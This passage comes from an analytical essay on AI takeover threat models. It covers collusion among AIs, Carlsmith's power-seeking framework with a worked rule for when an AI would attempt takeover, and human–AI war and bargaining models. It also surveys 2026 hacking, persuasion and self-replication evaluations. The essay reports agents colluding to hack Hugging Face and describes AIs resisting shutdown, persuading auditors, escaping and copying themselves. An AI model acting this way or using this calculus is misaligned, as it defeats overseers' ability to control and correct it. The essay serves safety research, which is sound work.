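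One critic of the essay calculated that 10^30 FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's yearly output. Computing will be cheaper by 2036, but the critic still expected governments to play a large part in funding and directing such a project. Rival countries would then compete fiercely for years beforehand, and might put the AIs to work on weapons, mining and surveillance rather than scientific research. The critic also doubted that anyone could usefully employ hundreds of millions of new workers within a year. Even a thousand office workers need careful organisation, and new products need prototypes, trials and approval from regulators.

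These are good reasons to doubt that the AIs would immediately make their owners enormously rich, but weaker reasons to doubt a takeover. Rebel AIs would not need customers or regulatory approval, though they would need time to build and test anything physical. Military use might even make a takeover easier by giving AIs control of weapons and well-protected sites. The critic still found an AI takeover plausible and thought it didn't depend on the huge number of copies.

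### Whether AIs would collude

A country's soldiers could usually overthrow its government if they all agreed to, so groups of people have something like a coordination DSA over a single country. Carlsmith asks how much of our comfort with this comes from trusting soldiers' values, and how much comes from other obstacles to a coup that AIs might not face in a takeover.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people are too quick to assume that AIs would conspire. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed a way to get trustworthy answers from a group of AIs even if none of them is trustworthy alone. Suppose a city needs a flood prevention plan. Several AIs propose plans, and other AIs, trained separately and rewarded for finding faults, check them for errors and deception. People choose a plan, and more AIs carry it out in small steps. A dishonest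 plan survives only if every critic that notices the problem keeps quiet.

Drexler restates the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, on his newsletter AI Prospects, and lists what makes collusion easier or harder. Collusion is easier among a few similar AIs that can talk freely, watch each other's behaviour over many rounds, and succeed even if some refuse to join in. Having many AIs with different histories and opposing objectives makes it harder, particularly if they can communicate only through narrow channels and one defector can ruin the plot. An AI that answers each question with no memory of earlier ones also cannot build trust with the others. Developers have commercial reasons to want much of this, since different systems checking each other's work tend to produce better answers. Drexler claims that people can build arrangements in which collusion fails, and accepts that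 it might succeed in others.

Yudkowsky disagrees. If 20 AIs much cleverer than us would all do better by cooperating, he thinks it is hubris to believe we can prevent it. Each AI might predict how the others would reason, and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. People would be left out because they couldn't predict the AIs well enough to join the deal. Drexler replies that dismissing a promising approach requires explicit assumptions and something close to a proof, and that appealing to the AIs' cleverness provides neither. Yudkowsky accepts that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asks what anyone could do with them that would protect the world from stronger ones six months later. Drexler would use them to plan, test and build defences before the stronger ones arrive.

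AIs with different goals might still work together against humanity. Suppose that two AIs each want to control the whole future, and that people will switch both off unless they cooperate. If they defeat humanity and then toss a coin for control, each has a 50% chance of getting everything it wants, instead of none. But people could offer one of them a better deal for exposing the other. The offer will tempt it only if it believes that people will keep their word and still have enough power to deliver.

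AIs that think alike are also less likely to betray each other. Suppose each of 20 AIs has a 95% chance of keeping quiet about a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If they are copies of one model that see the same evidence and always decide alike, it is 95%. AIs from different companies probably fall in between, because they learn from much of the same text. Drexler agrees that copies might back up each other's lies, and suggests treating them as a single source. People could also limit what copies tell each other, and rerun them from saved states to see whether their answers change. A commenter doubted that such limits would work for AIs operating over the internet, which is where most of the commercial demand is.

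In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in training and testing coordinated without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). This makes it hard to argue that AIs would need superhuman ability before they could coordinate against their developers' wishes. In remarks quoted by Import AI (2026), Cotra says the agents often wanted to help their "peers" even when this did nothing for their own tasks. She also says the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though this is an impression on a scale nobody has defined.

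However, the agents did not have a DSA, and Wijk and colleagues thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored. The agents also all came from one developer and could talk to each other, conditions in which Drexler would expect collusion to be relatively easy. We can therefore learn little from the incident about AIs from rival developers, or about systems designed to prevent collusion. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that such coordination could still help a later takeover, for example by leaving a company's security badly compromised, even if most of the AIs involved care only about their immediate tasks.

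### Whether many AIs are safer than one

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of how likely it is that one superintelligent AI, rather than several, will shape the future. They tentatively think several would be safer. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, humanity has about a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are a great many AIs, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. People might also gain some influence by joining a coalition of AIs, as small countries do in international politics.

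Whether having many AIs makes people safer depends on how many aligned AIs they need. If each of 20 AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88%. The chance is 13% for at least four and 4% for at least five. So if four aligned AIs can protect humanity, 20 AIs are safer than one, but if it takes five, one AI is safer. If shared training makes the AIs either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance stays at 10% however many there are. The case for having many AIs is therefore strongest when they differ from each other, which is also when collusion is hardest.

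Many AIs might also fight each other, and people could die in the fighting even if some of the AIs were trying to protect them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that gambling once on a single AI might be safer if such conflict were likely enough to persist.

To predict which outcome is more likely, they imagine that the first power-seeking AI prepares an attack on its rivals, while the next one prepares a defence. The first AI ends up alone if

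attack time < head start + defence time.

The length of the takeoff doesn't matter in this model, because it is the same for both AIs. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the defence takes 3 and the head start is 15, the defender is ready on day 18 and survives. If the head start is 60 days and the attack takes 6, the attack is ready before the defender can start preparing. Head starts of several weeks to several months, like those between today's leading models, would be long enough for an AI that could attack within days but perhaps not for one that needed a year.

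Attack may well be faster than defence, at least in hacking. If a system has 100 flaws and an attacker and a defender each find one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender fixes the flaw the attacker found. A defender that fixes 90 of them, though, will stop that attacker 90% of the time. The model also assumes that nobody works on defence until the second AI has finished its takeoff. If people and weaker AIs do some of the work earlier, as Drexler proposes, the attacker will have less time to act before the defence is ready.

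## How likely success must be before an AI would try

An AI that could take over, alone or with others, might still decide not to. Few attempts are certain to succeed, and whether one is worth the risk depends on what the AI would gain by succeeding, what it would lose by failing, and what it could have without trying. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) sets out what must be true for an attempt to make sense from the AI's point of view.

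Four of his conditions concern the AI as an agent. It must be able to make plans, compare them and carry them out. Its behaviour must come from that planning, since a chatbot may be able to write a good plan without choosing its own words for their effects. It must stick to a plan long enough to finish it. Finally, it must consider taking over as an option, which people pursuing everyday goals don't usually do, and it must know enough about the world to see a way of doing it.

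Two more conditions concern the AI's goals. It must care, at least in part, about causing some outcome in the world, because power is mainly useful as a means to that. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead to leave time to take over and then use its power. An AI that only wants to deliver a coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes a month. Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet most of these conditions, because an AI that can run a business has to make plans, carry them out and care about results. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many useful tasks are short.

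The remaining condition is that the AI's incentives favour an attempt. Carlsmith divides these incentives into five factors. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, a 2025 revision of the framework, illustrates them with an employee tempted to hack her company's payment system and flee abroad with $10 million.

| Factor | For the AI | For the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Non-takeover satisfaction | How much it values its best option other than takeover | How happy she is with her job and salary |
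| Ambition | How much it values having taken over, leaving aside what it did to get there | How much she wants $10 million and a life on the run |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way | How much she minds lying and stealing |
| Takeover success probability | Its estimate of its chance of success | About 50% |
| Failed-takeover aversion | How much it dislikes trying and failing | How much she fears getting caught |

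### Why the classic argument needs takeover to be easy

Carlsmith uses these factors to restate the argument for expecting takeover that he finds in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work:

1. People will build AIs that meet the conditions on agency and goals.
2. Some of these AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by a very wide variety of methods.
3. Most of them will see at least some benefit in having taken over.
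4. With so many methods available, an AI will find one that its inhibitions allow.
5. Success will be so likely that the AI need not worry about failing.
6. So the AI will choose to take over.

His central finding is that this argument depends very heavily on takeover being easy. Bostrom imagined an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. That makes sense only if takeover involves almost no effort or risk. If there were even a 1% chance that the attempt would end with the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed, the AI would probably do better not to try.

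An AI with many ways to take power can get around its inhibitions. One that refuses to lie might find a form of deception that it doesn't count as lying, and one that refuses to kill might build another AI that will. But if its only route to power involves lying to its engineers and hacking into data centres, fairly crude training against lying and hacking might be enough to stop it.

Whether most AIs would benefit from taking over depends on what kind of takeover they could achieve. Someone might accept a flourishing kingdom as a gift but not want it if they had to bomb it to ruins first. An AI may also have other goals that a takeover would disrupt. A person who wanted both to make a paperclip and to spend the week with their family would not leave home for a month of hacking to be surer of the paperclip. A defender of the classic argument can reply that the AI will be powerful enough to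 take over without damaging what it gains or giving up anything else it wants, but that would require an AI even more capable than the one in the original argument.

Carlsmith agrees that an AI with that much power would be extremely dangerous. He suspects many sceptics doubt such AIs will exist, and would worry much more if they expected them. But the argument does not carry over to AIs that might well fail to take over, or that have only a few ways to succeed. He thinks those AIs matter a great deal, because they will probably come first and could help people prepare for stronger ones.

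### A simple rule for when an AI would try

Carlsmith doesn't give a formula, but a simplified rule shows how his factors trade off. Let S be the value to the AI of success, F the value to it of failure, B the value of its best peaceful alternative, and c the cost to it of the means it would have to use. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F − c. Assuming that it prefers success to failure, it attempts a takeover when

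p > (B + c − F) ÷ (S − F).

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI and failure is worth 0. An AI that gets little from peace (B = 5) and has no scruples (c = 0) will try when its chance of success is above 5%. One that is fairly content with its peaceful options (B = 60) needs a chance above 60%. If it also dislikes deception and violence enough that using them takes 20 off the value of trying (c = 20), it needs a chance above 80%. An AI with B = 90 and c = 20 would never try, because even certain success would be worth only 80 to it, less than the 90 it gets from peace.

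Fear of failure can matter just as much. If failure were worth −100 to the AI with B = 5, it would need a chance of success above 52.5%, instead of the 5% it would need if failure were worth 0. An AI that expects its developers to delete it anyway has nothing to lose by trying. If peace and failure are both worth 0 to it and it has no scruples, any chance of success is enough.

The rule assumes that the AI weighs outcomes by their probability, which a real AI might not do. Nobody knows how to measure B or S for a real system. The rule also counts the AI's inhibitions about the means whether or not the attempt succeeds. Carlsmith counts them only in the cases where it succeeds, which would lower the 80% above to 75%.

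But the rule does show why there is no single level of capability at which misalignment becomes decisive. Suppose that successive generations of AI have a 10%, 40%, 70% and 99% chance of taking over. The AI that needs a 5% chance of success would try in the first generation, the one that needs 60% in the third, and the one that needs 80% in the fourth. The first critical try, in Carlsmith's sense, comes when an AI is able to disempower everyone, but the chance of success it needs before trying depends on its motives. As the chance of success rises, more kinds of misalignment become dangerous and the details of the AI's goals matter much less. Even slight ambition is dangerous when success is nearly certain, since an AI with a 99% chance would try even if it valued peace at 98 and success at 100.

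The same reasoning applies to AIs that have to work together. Carlsmith notes that an AI would probably gain less from a takeover if it had to share power with AIs that have different values. If four AIs split control equally and each values its quarter at 25, an AI with B = 20 needs a chance of success above 80%, compared with 20% if it could have everything. But an AI with modest aims might value a quarter of the world almost as much as all of it, so sharing would do little to deter it.

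Developers can make a takeover attempt less attractive to an AI by reducing its chance of success or by changing what the AI wants. Carlsmith calls these "option control" and "motivation control", and thinks people have paid too little attention to combining them. Societies similarly prevent crime partly by making it hard to get away with and partly by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither method has to work perfectly on its own.

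### Whether an AI would rather trade

In a reply to Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that agents with different values usually do better by trading than by fighting. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and buy a huge number of them. If it tried to conquer the world instead, it would have to pay for a war, other AIs with different goals would fight back, and it might lose everything. Barnett says that almost no one else fully shares his values, yet the world hasn't violently disempowered him. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) makes a similar case for compromise between agents competing for power.

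One commenter thought Barnett was denying that takeover would be easy. Barnett replied that a takeover could be easy and still not worth attempting, because its advantage over compromise might shrink as it got easier. In the rule, B may rise along with p. For example, if an AI's chance of success rises from 40% to 90% as it becomes more capable, while the value of what it can earn legally rises from 50 to 95, it has no reason to attempt a takeover at either stage.

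The usual reply is that trade depends on the parties having roughly equal power. Barnett's evidence comes from a world in which no person can defeat everyone else, so even selfish people have to bargain. A far more powerful party might not have to, just as people do not negotiate with ants before building on an anthill.

This reply is partly right. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* explains that if fighting harms both sides, there are always settlements that both prefer to war, however unequal the sides are. But the weaker side may get very little. *Agenda: Infrastructure for Trading with Partially Misaligned AIs* describes a hypothetical AI that is 99.9% sure it could take over and offers humanity 0.1% of the reachable universe in exchange for the rest. People would be far better off accepting than fighting a war they would almost certainly lose, but they would still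 lose control of the future.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that a misaligned AI would be more likely to cooperate with people or avoid them than to subjugate them. Very unequal species do sometimes benefit each other. Beekeepers protect bees and bees make honey, but the beekeepers decide where the hives go. People could likewise benefit from trading with AIs and still have no say in civilisation's future.

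Another difficulty for Barnett is that AIs could do terrible harm without breaking the law. One commenter imagined AIs persuading politicians to legalise heat pollution, then building factories across the ocean floor until the seas boil. Barnett said he would count something like this as violent and unlawful, but he conceded that his argument does not address people gradually and voluntarily handing control to AIs. Someone else expected AIs to see almost no value in the peaceful alternatives, because AI and human values would barely overlap and people could not credibly promise AIs a share of the future. If so, B is close to zero and the prospect of trade won't restrain AIs much.

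### Why both sides might fight anyway

Two sides can both prefer a deal to war and still end up fighting. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies a standard model of war to AIs with roughly human-level power. In the model, two sides compete for a pot of resources, and the winner of a war gets whatever the war doesn't destroy. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of it by fighting. Any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

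Such a deal may be impossible if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AIs and the humans each think they have a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the pot from war, and no split can give both sides that much. Goldstein thinks disagreements like this are especially likely between humans and AIs. Nobody can convert an AI's test scores into its odds of winning a war, there has never been such a war to learn from, and both sides have reasons to bluff. Some people may also refuse to believe that it is possible to bargain with an AI.

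Even if people and the AIs agree about the odds, they may expect those odds to change. Suppose the AIs have a 20% chance of winning today but will have an 80% chance next year. If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pot. If they wait, the AIs will be able to demand at least 64%, leaving people with 36% or less. The AIs could promise to settle for less, but nothing would force them to keep the promise once they were stronger. People therefore have a reason to attack early, which gives the AIs a reason to attack first. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent this kind of shift in power. It is also hard to compromise over an off-switch, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later negotiation.

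Goldstein accepts that his model stops applying when one side is vastly stronger, because the stronger side can then win while losing almost nothing. The model is therefore most useful for AIs with a real but uncertain chance of winning, which get little attention in the classic argument.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that existing law makes conflict more likely. The law treats an AI as its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to retrain or switch off an AI that shares 40% of its goals if it could have one that shares 80%. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down. They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would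 achieve little, since it already expects to be switched off.

They propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because if either side broke it, nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce smaller deals, such as giving an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Over many such deals, each side would have more to gain from the other's survival than from its destruction. A simple right not to be switched off would not have this effect, because it only moves power from one side to the other, and people could not credibly promise to keep respecting it.

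These rights raise B, but owning property could also help an AI prepare an attempt, which would raise p, and it isn't obvious which would rise faster. People would also need to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein point out that even if AIs were better than humans at every task, they might gain by leaving people the work where the AIs' lead was smallest. Even so, human work might not be worth more to an AI than the land and energy that people use. Salib and Goldstein do not claim that these rights would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

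### AIs that try too early

Carlsmith assumes that the AI judges its chances fairly well. An AI would decide whether to try based on its own estimate, which could be wrong. If an AI that requires a 60% chance of success believes it has 70% when it really has 10%, it will try and probably fail. An AI that underestimates its chances might do nothing for years after it could have won.

People might be able to talk an overconfident AI out of trying. In another scenario in the *Agenda*, an AI offers not to attempt a takeover in return for a share of the future, and its developers then reveal defences that it had not accounted for. Its real chance of success turns out to be about 5%, so it settles for less. Revealing defences is risky, though, because the AI may find a way around them.

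An AI with an accurate view of its chances might also try early if it does not expect a better opportunity. Suppose it has a 30% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance next year. If there is a 50% chance that its developers will leave its goals alone until then, waiting gives it a 45% chance of eventual success, so it should wait. If that chance is only 20%, waiting gives it an 18% chance of success, so it should try now. Frequent retraining may therefore push misaligned AIs into attempts that will probably fail, though a 30% chance of takeover is still terrible for everyone else.

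A failed attempt could be a valuable warning. Catching an AI trying to seize power when it believed the opportunity was real would be much stronger evidence about its goals than most laboratory tests. But people couldn't count on every attempt failing. If three AIs each made an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, there would be a 27% chance that at least one succeeded.

The AIs that failed would also be unrepresentative, because they would tend to be overconfident, have little to lose, or expect their developers to replace them soon. Fixing their flaws might do nothing about a more patient AI with equally bad goals. Retraining an AI after a failed attempt might remove its desire for power, or might just teach it to wait for a better opportunity.

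People might not recognise a warning. Carlsmith expects that some takeovers would begin with AIs seeking a little more freedom or a few more resources, and developers could easily treat an early attempt as an ordinary bug. Even the attack on Hugging Face was hard to interpret, since Cotra felt it resembled much of a takeover, but it seems to have been mainly about how a test was scored. A long period without attempts would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that AIs have good goals or that they are waiting for better odds.

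## Strategic skill and other particular abilities

An AI's chance of taking over depends partly on what it is good at. Skill at proving theorems would help much less directly than skill at outmanoeuvring people. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2025, benwr proposed a threshold based on strategic skill. An AI crosses it when it becomes a "strategically superhuman agent", meaning one that is better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world.

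Strategic action in this sense covers at least three abilities. An agent has to predict how the world will behave, especially individual people and groups. It has to persuade, manipulate, delegate and build coalitions. It also has to plan and gather resources over years, adjusting its plans as circumstances change. Humans with these skills tend to be leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen, so benwr is especially afraid of efforts to build AIs for those jobs.

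The argument for the threshold runs roughly as follows:

1. To take control, an AI would have to get the better of the groups of people who have it now.
2. An AI that is worse than those groups at strategic action would fail, however good it is at other things.
3. An AI that is better than they are can pay or persuade people to do whatever it can't do itself.
4. So takeover becomes a danger no earlier than AIs with human-level strategic skill, and probably soon after them.

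benwr thinks that an AI could be dangerous without being an AGI on most definitions, because it could get people to do what it can't. An AI that can't solve a Rubik's cube by hand, for example, can hire somebody to solve it. Once strategically superhuman agents exist, people are safe only if the agents' goals are compatible with human interests or if people can correctly judge and limit what the agents can do. Otherwise, people might survive for a while as "pawns" rather than "players", until the AIs had machines to replace human manual labor.

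An AI can make up for most skills it lacks by hiring or persuading people who have them. But it can't hire anyone to do what no human can do, such as designing a weapon that nobody understands. It can easily hire a driver or a chemist, but perhaps not an officer who guards nuclear weapons. Anyone it hires may also work out what is going on and tell the police.

### How much better an AI would have to be

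One commenter objected that if people use AI systems to help them plan and negotiate, a strategically superhuman agent has to outperform people who have that help, and it might never do so however capable AI becomes. In reply, benwr accepted that human strategic ability changes over time, as it did when somebody invented crowdfunding. People might in principle stay ahead, but benwr doesn't put much hope in this, because AIs could use most of the same aids. The exceptions would be improvements to humans themselves, such as connecting brains to computers.

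Another commenter imagined a small agent running on a laptop, with bad goals, no limits on its abilities and very little money, and presumed that humanity would not have lost. benwr replied that the example does not fit the definition, which concerns taking strategic action rather than reasoning about it. An agent in a perfect simulation with no effect on the outside world has no strategic power, and one on a laptop is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. The commenter still doubted that those groups were very powerful without a lot of money, but agreed that an AI with better strategy than any human and $10 billion could do "a fair bit of damage".

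This reply defends the threshold but makes it harder to apply, because whether a model counts as strategically superhuman now depends on its money and allies as well as its skill. Reaching the threshold may also not be enough for takeover. The human group that is best at strategic action today does not rule the world, because other groups can combine against it. An AI only slightly better than that group would face the same problem.

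Bostrom set a much higher bar in *Superintelligence*. He listed six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI take control, which *Superintelligence 8*, a post from the reading group on his book, summarises:

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
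| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support |
| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover |

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilisation. An AI with one superpower might use it to gain others. A system that was extremely good at AI research but hopeless with people could build itself better social skills. A dangerous AI could then acquire strategic skill late, perhaps quite suddenly. benwr raises the possibility that an AI that improved itself very fast might still struggle to learn strategy because it would have little chance to practise on real people, but doesn't find this plausible.

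The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that more intelligence always brings a corresponding increase in power. Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans far more powerful than other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increases before humans appeared had no such effect, and that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a person is to a mouse. A member of the reading group added that people 20,000 years ago had few of our powers, since most of them come from knowledge accumulated later. AIs can learn much of that knowledge from what people have written, but they can't get factories, armies or anyone's obedience that way.

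### When one ability might be enough

An AI might also become dangerous through one ability without having a superpower in Bostrom's sense. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) argues that people worry about superintelligence because they assume it includes whatever skills a takeover needs, and that an AI with only those skills would be just as dangerous. He calls these skills "crucial capabilities", and his main examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. In some circumstances an AI needn't be superhuman at all, since even someone of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a large nuclear arsenal.

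Sotala's examples are mostly ways of doing damage, which he distinguishes from gaining control. He defines a "major strategic advantage" as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning serious global harm with ten million or more deaths. That falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage. Several weak AIs might each attack early to keep a rival from winning first, and kill huge numbers of people before anyone contained them. Humans would still be in charge afterwards, but the disruption might leave them less able to handle the next dangerous AI.

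A plague that killed everyone is the best counterexample to benwr's claim that strategic skill must come first. An AI that designed such a plague would not need to run a government or build a coalition. It would still need laboratory work, so it would have to control equipment or get people to help without understanding what they were making. That takes some social skill and planning, but perhaps no more than an ordinary criminal has.

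People may also change the rules to stop an AI that can do only one thing well. A member of the reading group imagined an AI that traded shares so well that it gathered trillions of dollars. Another thought that the world would shut the stock markets before allowing that, or make traders turn up in person and sign on paper. The AI would then have a nominal fortune but no means of enforcing its claims. Sotala describes a subtler case in which a company's AI adviser has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. The adviser doesn't have to escape because it makes the decisions in practice while remaining officially confined.

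Nobody has settled which ability would be decisive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this as an open research question, including whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through extreme persuasion rather than force or economic strength. Hacking and persuasion are good test cases because researchers have measured both in models from 2026.

### From breaking into a network to controlling the world

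The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges AISI was then using, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It finished a 32-step attack on a small company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10.

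AISI then spent five months preparing a harder range called Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier company network, it had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. In the test, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told it to recover the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research department's main administrator account, and gave it no other guidance.

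OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models devised new techniques, tested them in experiments, and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. The UK's AI minister said he had not expected any model to solve the range until 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*.

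Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and an important Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network from the start. Most importantly, the network had automated protection but no defenders, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI thinks the models could have done better with more money or better tools.

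An AI that can do this is still far from controlling the world. It has to enter the systems that matter, some of which have no internet connection, stay there undetected, and then turn its access into lasting power. With the passwords to a power grid, it could cause or threaten a blackout, but engineers can disconnect computers, restore backups and operate some equipment by hand. A government that loses its computers for a month still has soldiers who follow its orders.

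Money would not be much of an obstacle. At $168 a run, 1,000 attacks like the one on Zero Energy would cost $168,000. Secrecy might be harder. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of attracting attention in each network it enters, and that a single discovery would put everyone on guard. Its chance of getting through 300 networks unnoticed is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If victims kept quiet or disagreed about who had attacked them, the AI could get away with many more mistakes.

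Hacking is more useful to an AI for escaping human control than for taking power. An AI that could take over its developer's computers might copy itself elsewhere, hide what it was doing, or interfere with its successor's training. It would still need other abilities, or a lot of human help, to gain control of anything outside those computers.

### From winning an argument to winning obedience

An AI might get that help by persuasion, as benwr suggests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI and the University of Oxford, tested how persuasive current AI is in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked for about 14 minutes to an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.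 The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 winners from a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice and 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
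| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to persuade by giving information | 13 to 14 |

The debaters chose the topics, and the best persuaders in each skilled group could win up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 ordinary people, tournament winners and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, while those who had talked to canvassers from a fundraising firm gave 6.6 pence more.

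The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

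Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, people who had talked to the AI about the charity were no longer detectably more generous. The AI's lasting effect was still larger than the humans', but a shift of about two points on a policy question would not be enough to bring down a government.

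Persuading somebody to help with a takeover would be much harder. They might have to break the law, risk their job or their life, and keep a secret from their family, and continue even as other people tried to change their mind. The fact that people in the study gave away a few more pence of an unexpected bonus is weak evidence about whether anyone would do this. Those people also had no existing relationship with their persuader and mostly no strong reason to distrust it, whereas officials dealing with a suspected rogue AI would have training and colleagues to consult.

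An AI doesn't have to persuade most people. If it contacts 100,000 people with useful access and one in 10,000 agrees to help, it gains ten helpers, which might be enough. But if one in 1,000 reports it, 100 people will have reported it. Persuasion on this scale works only if the AI can pick likely helpers in advance or make its early requests look innocent. Both depend on understanding people rather than on producing more facts than people can check.

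An AI's overseers may be easier for it to influence than strangers, because they talk to it every day and often rely on it for information. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on its auditors. They do not know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or grow. Their experiment suggests that keeping an AI's messages to its overseers short and slow would be a partial defence, though the AI would still be as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater.

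### Surviving and planning alone

An AI that escaped its developers would also have to keep itself running. AISI's RepliBench tests the abilities this requires, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying a model onto new computers, and keeping access to them. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the five best models from the third quarter of 2025 did well at getting money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep access. Those models are more than a year old, and the models that solved Zero Energy would probably do better at anything involving computer security.

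RepliBench is more informative when models fail than when they pass. It tests the steps of replication separately and in simplified environments, so a model that can't do them probably can't replicate on its own, but a model with a perfect score might still fail in the real world. Successful replication also wouldn't by itself give an AI power. A computer worm can survive for years on forgotten machines without giving its author control over anybody. But replication makes an AI harder to switch off, which could give it much more time to work on everything else a takeover requires.

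There is less evidence about how well AIs plan over years than about any other part of benwr's definition. Software tasks give a rough idea of how AIs cope with much shorter projects. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. AISI also has a separate set of cyber tasks that take experts up to 12 hours. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the best models had become too good for AISI to find the point at which they become unreliable. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra typically kept working for almost two days, but it had one fixed goal and nobody was trying to outwit it.

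Running a business comes closer to strategic action, since it involves haggling customers, unreliable suppliers and mistakes that add up. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and let employees talk it into discounts. Much better models have come out since, so the experiment is more useful as an example of how to run such a test than as evidence of what AIs can do now. Even running a shop profitably would not show that an AI could beat a government. Longer plans are also hard to test, because trying a five-year plan against real opponents takes five years, and a faster simulation is only as accurate as its model of how people behave.

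Companies will nevertheless collect this kind of evidence without meaning to. If AIs begin managing large businesses and outperform the best human managers, people will learn that AIs have much of the skill benwr describes. By then, the AIs will also have some of the resources.

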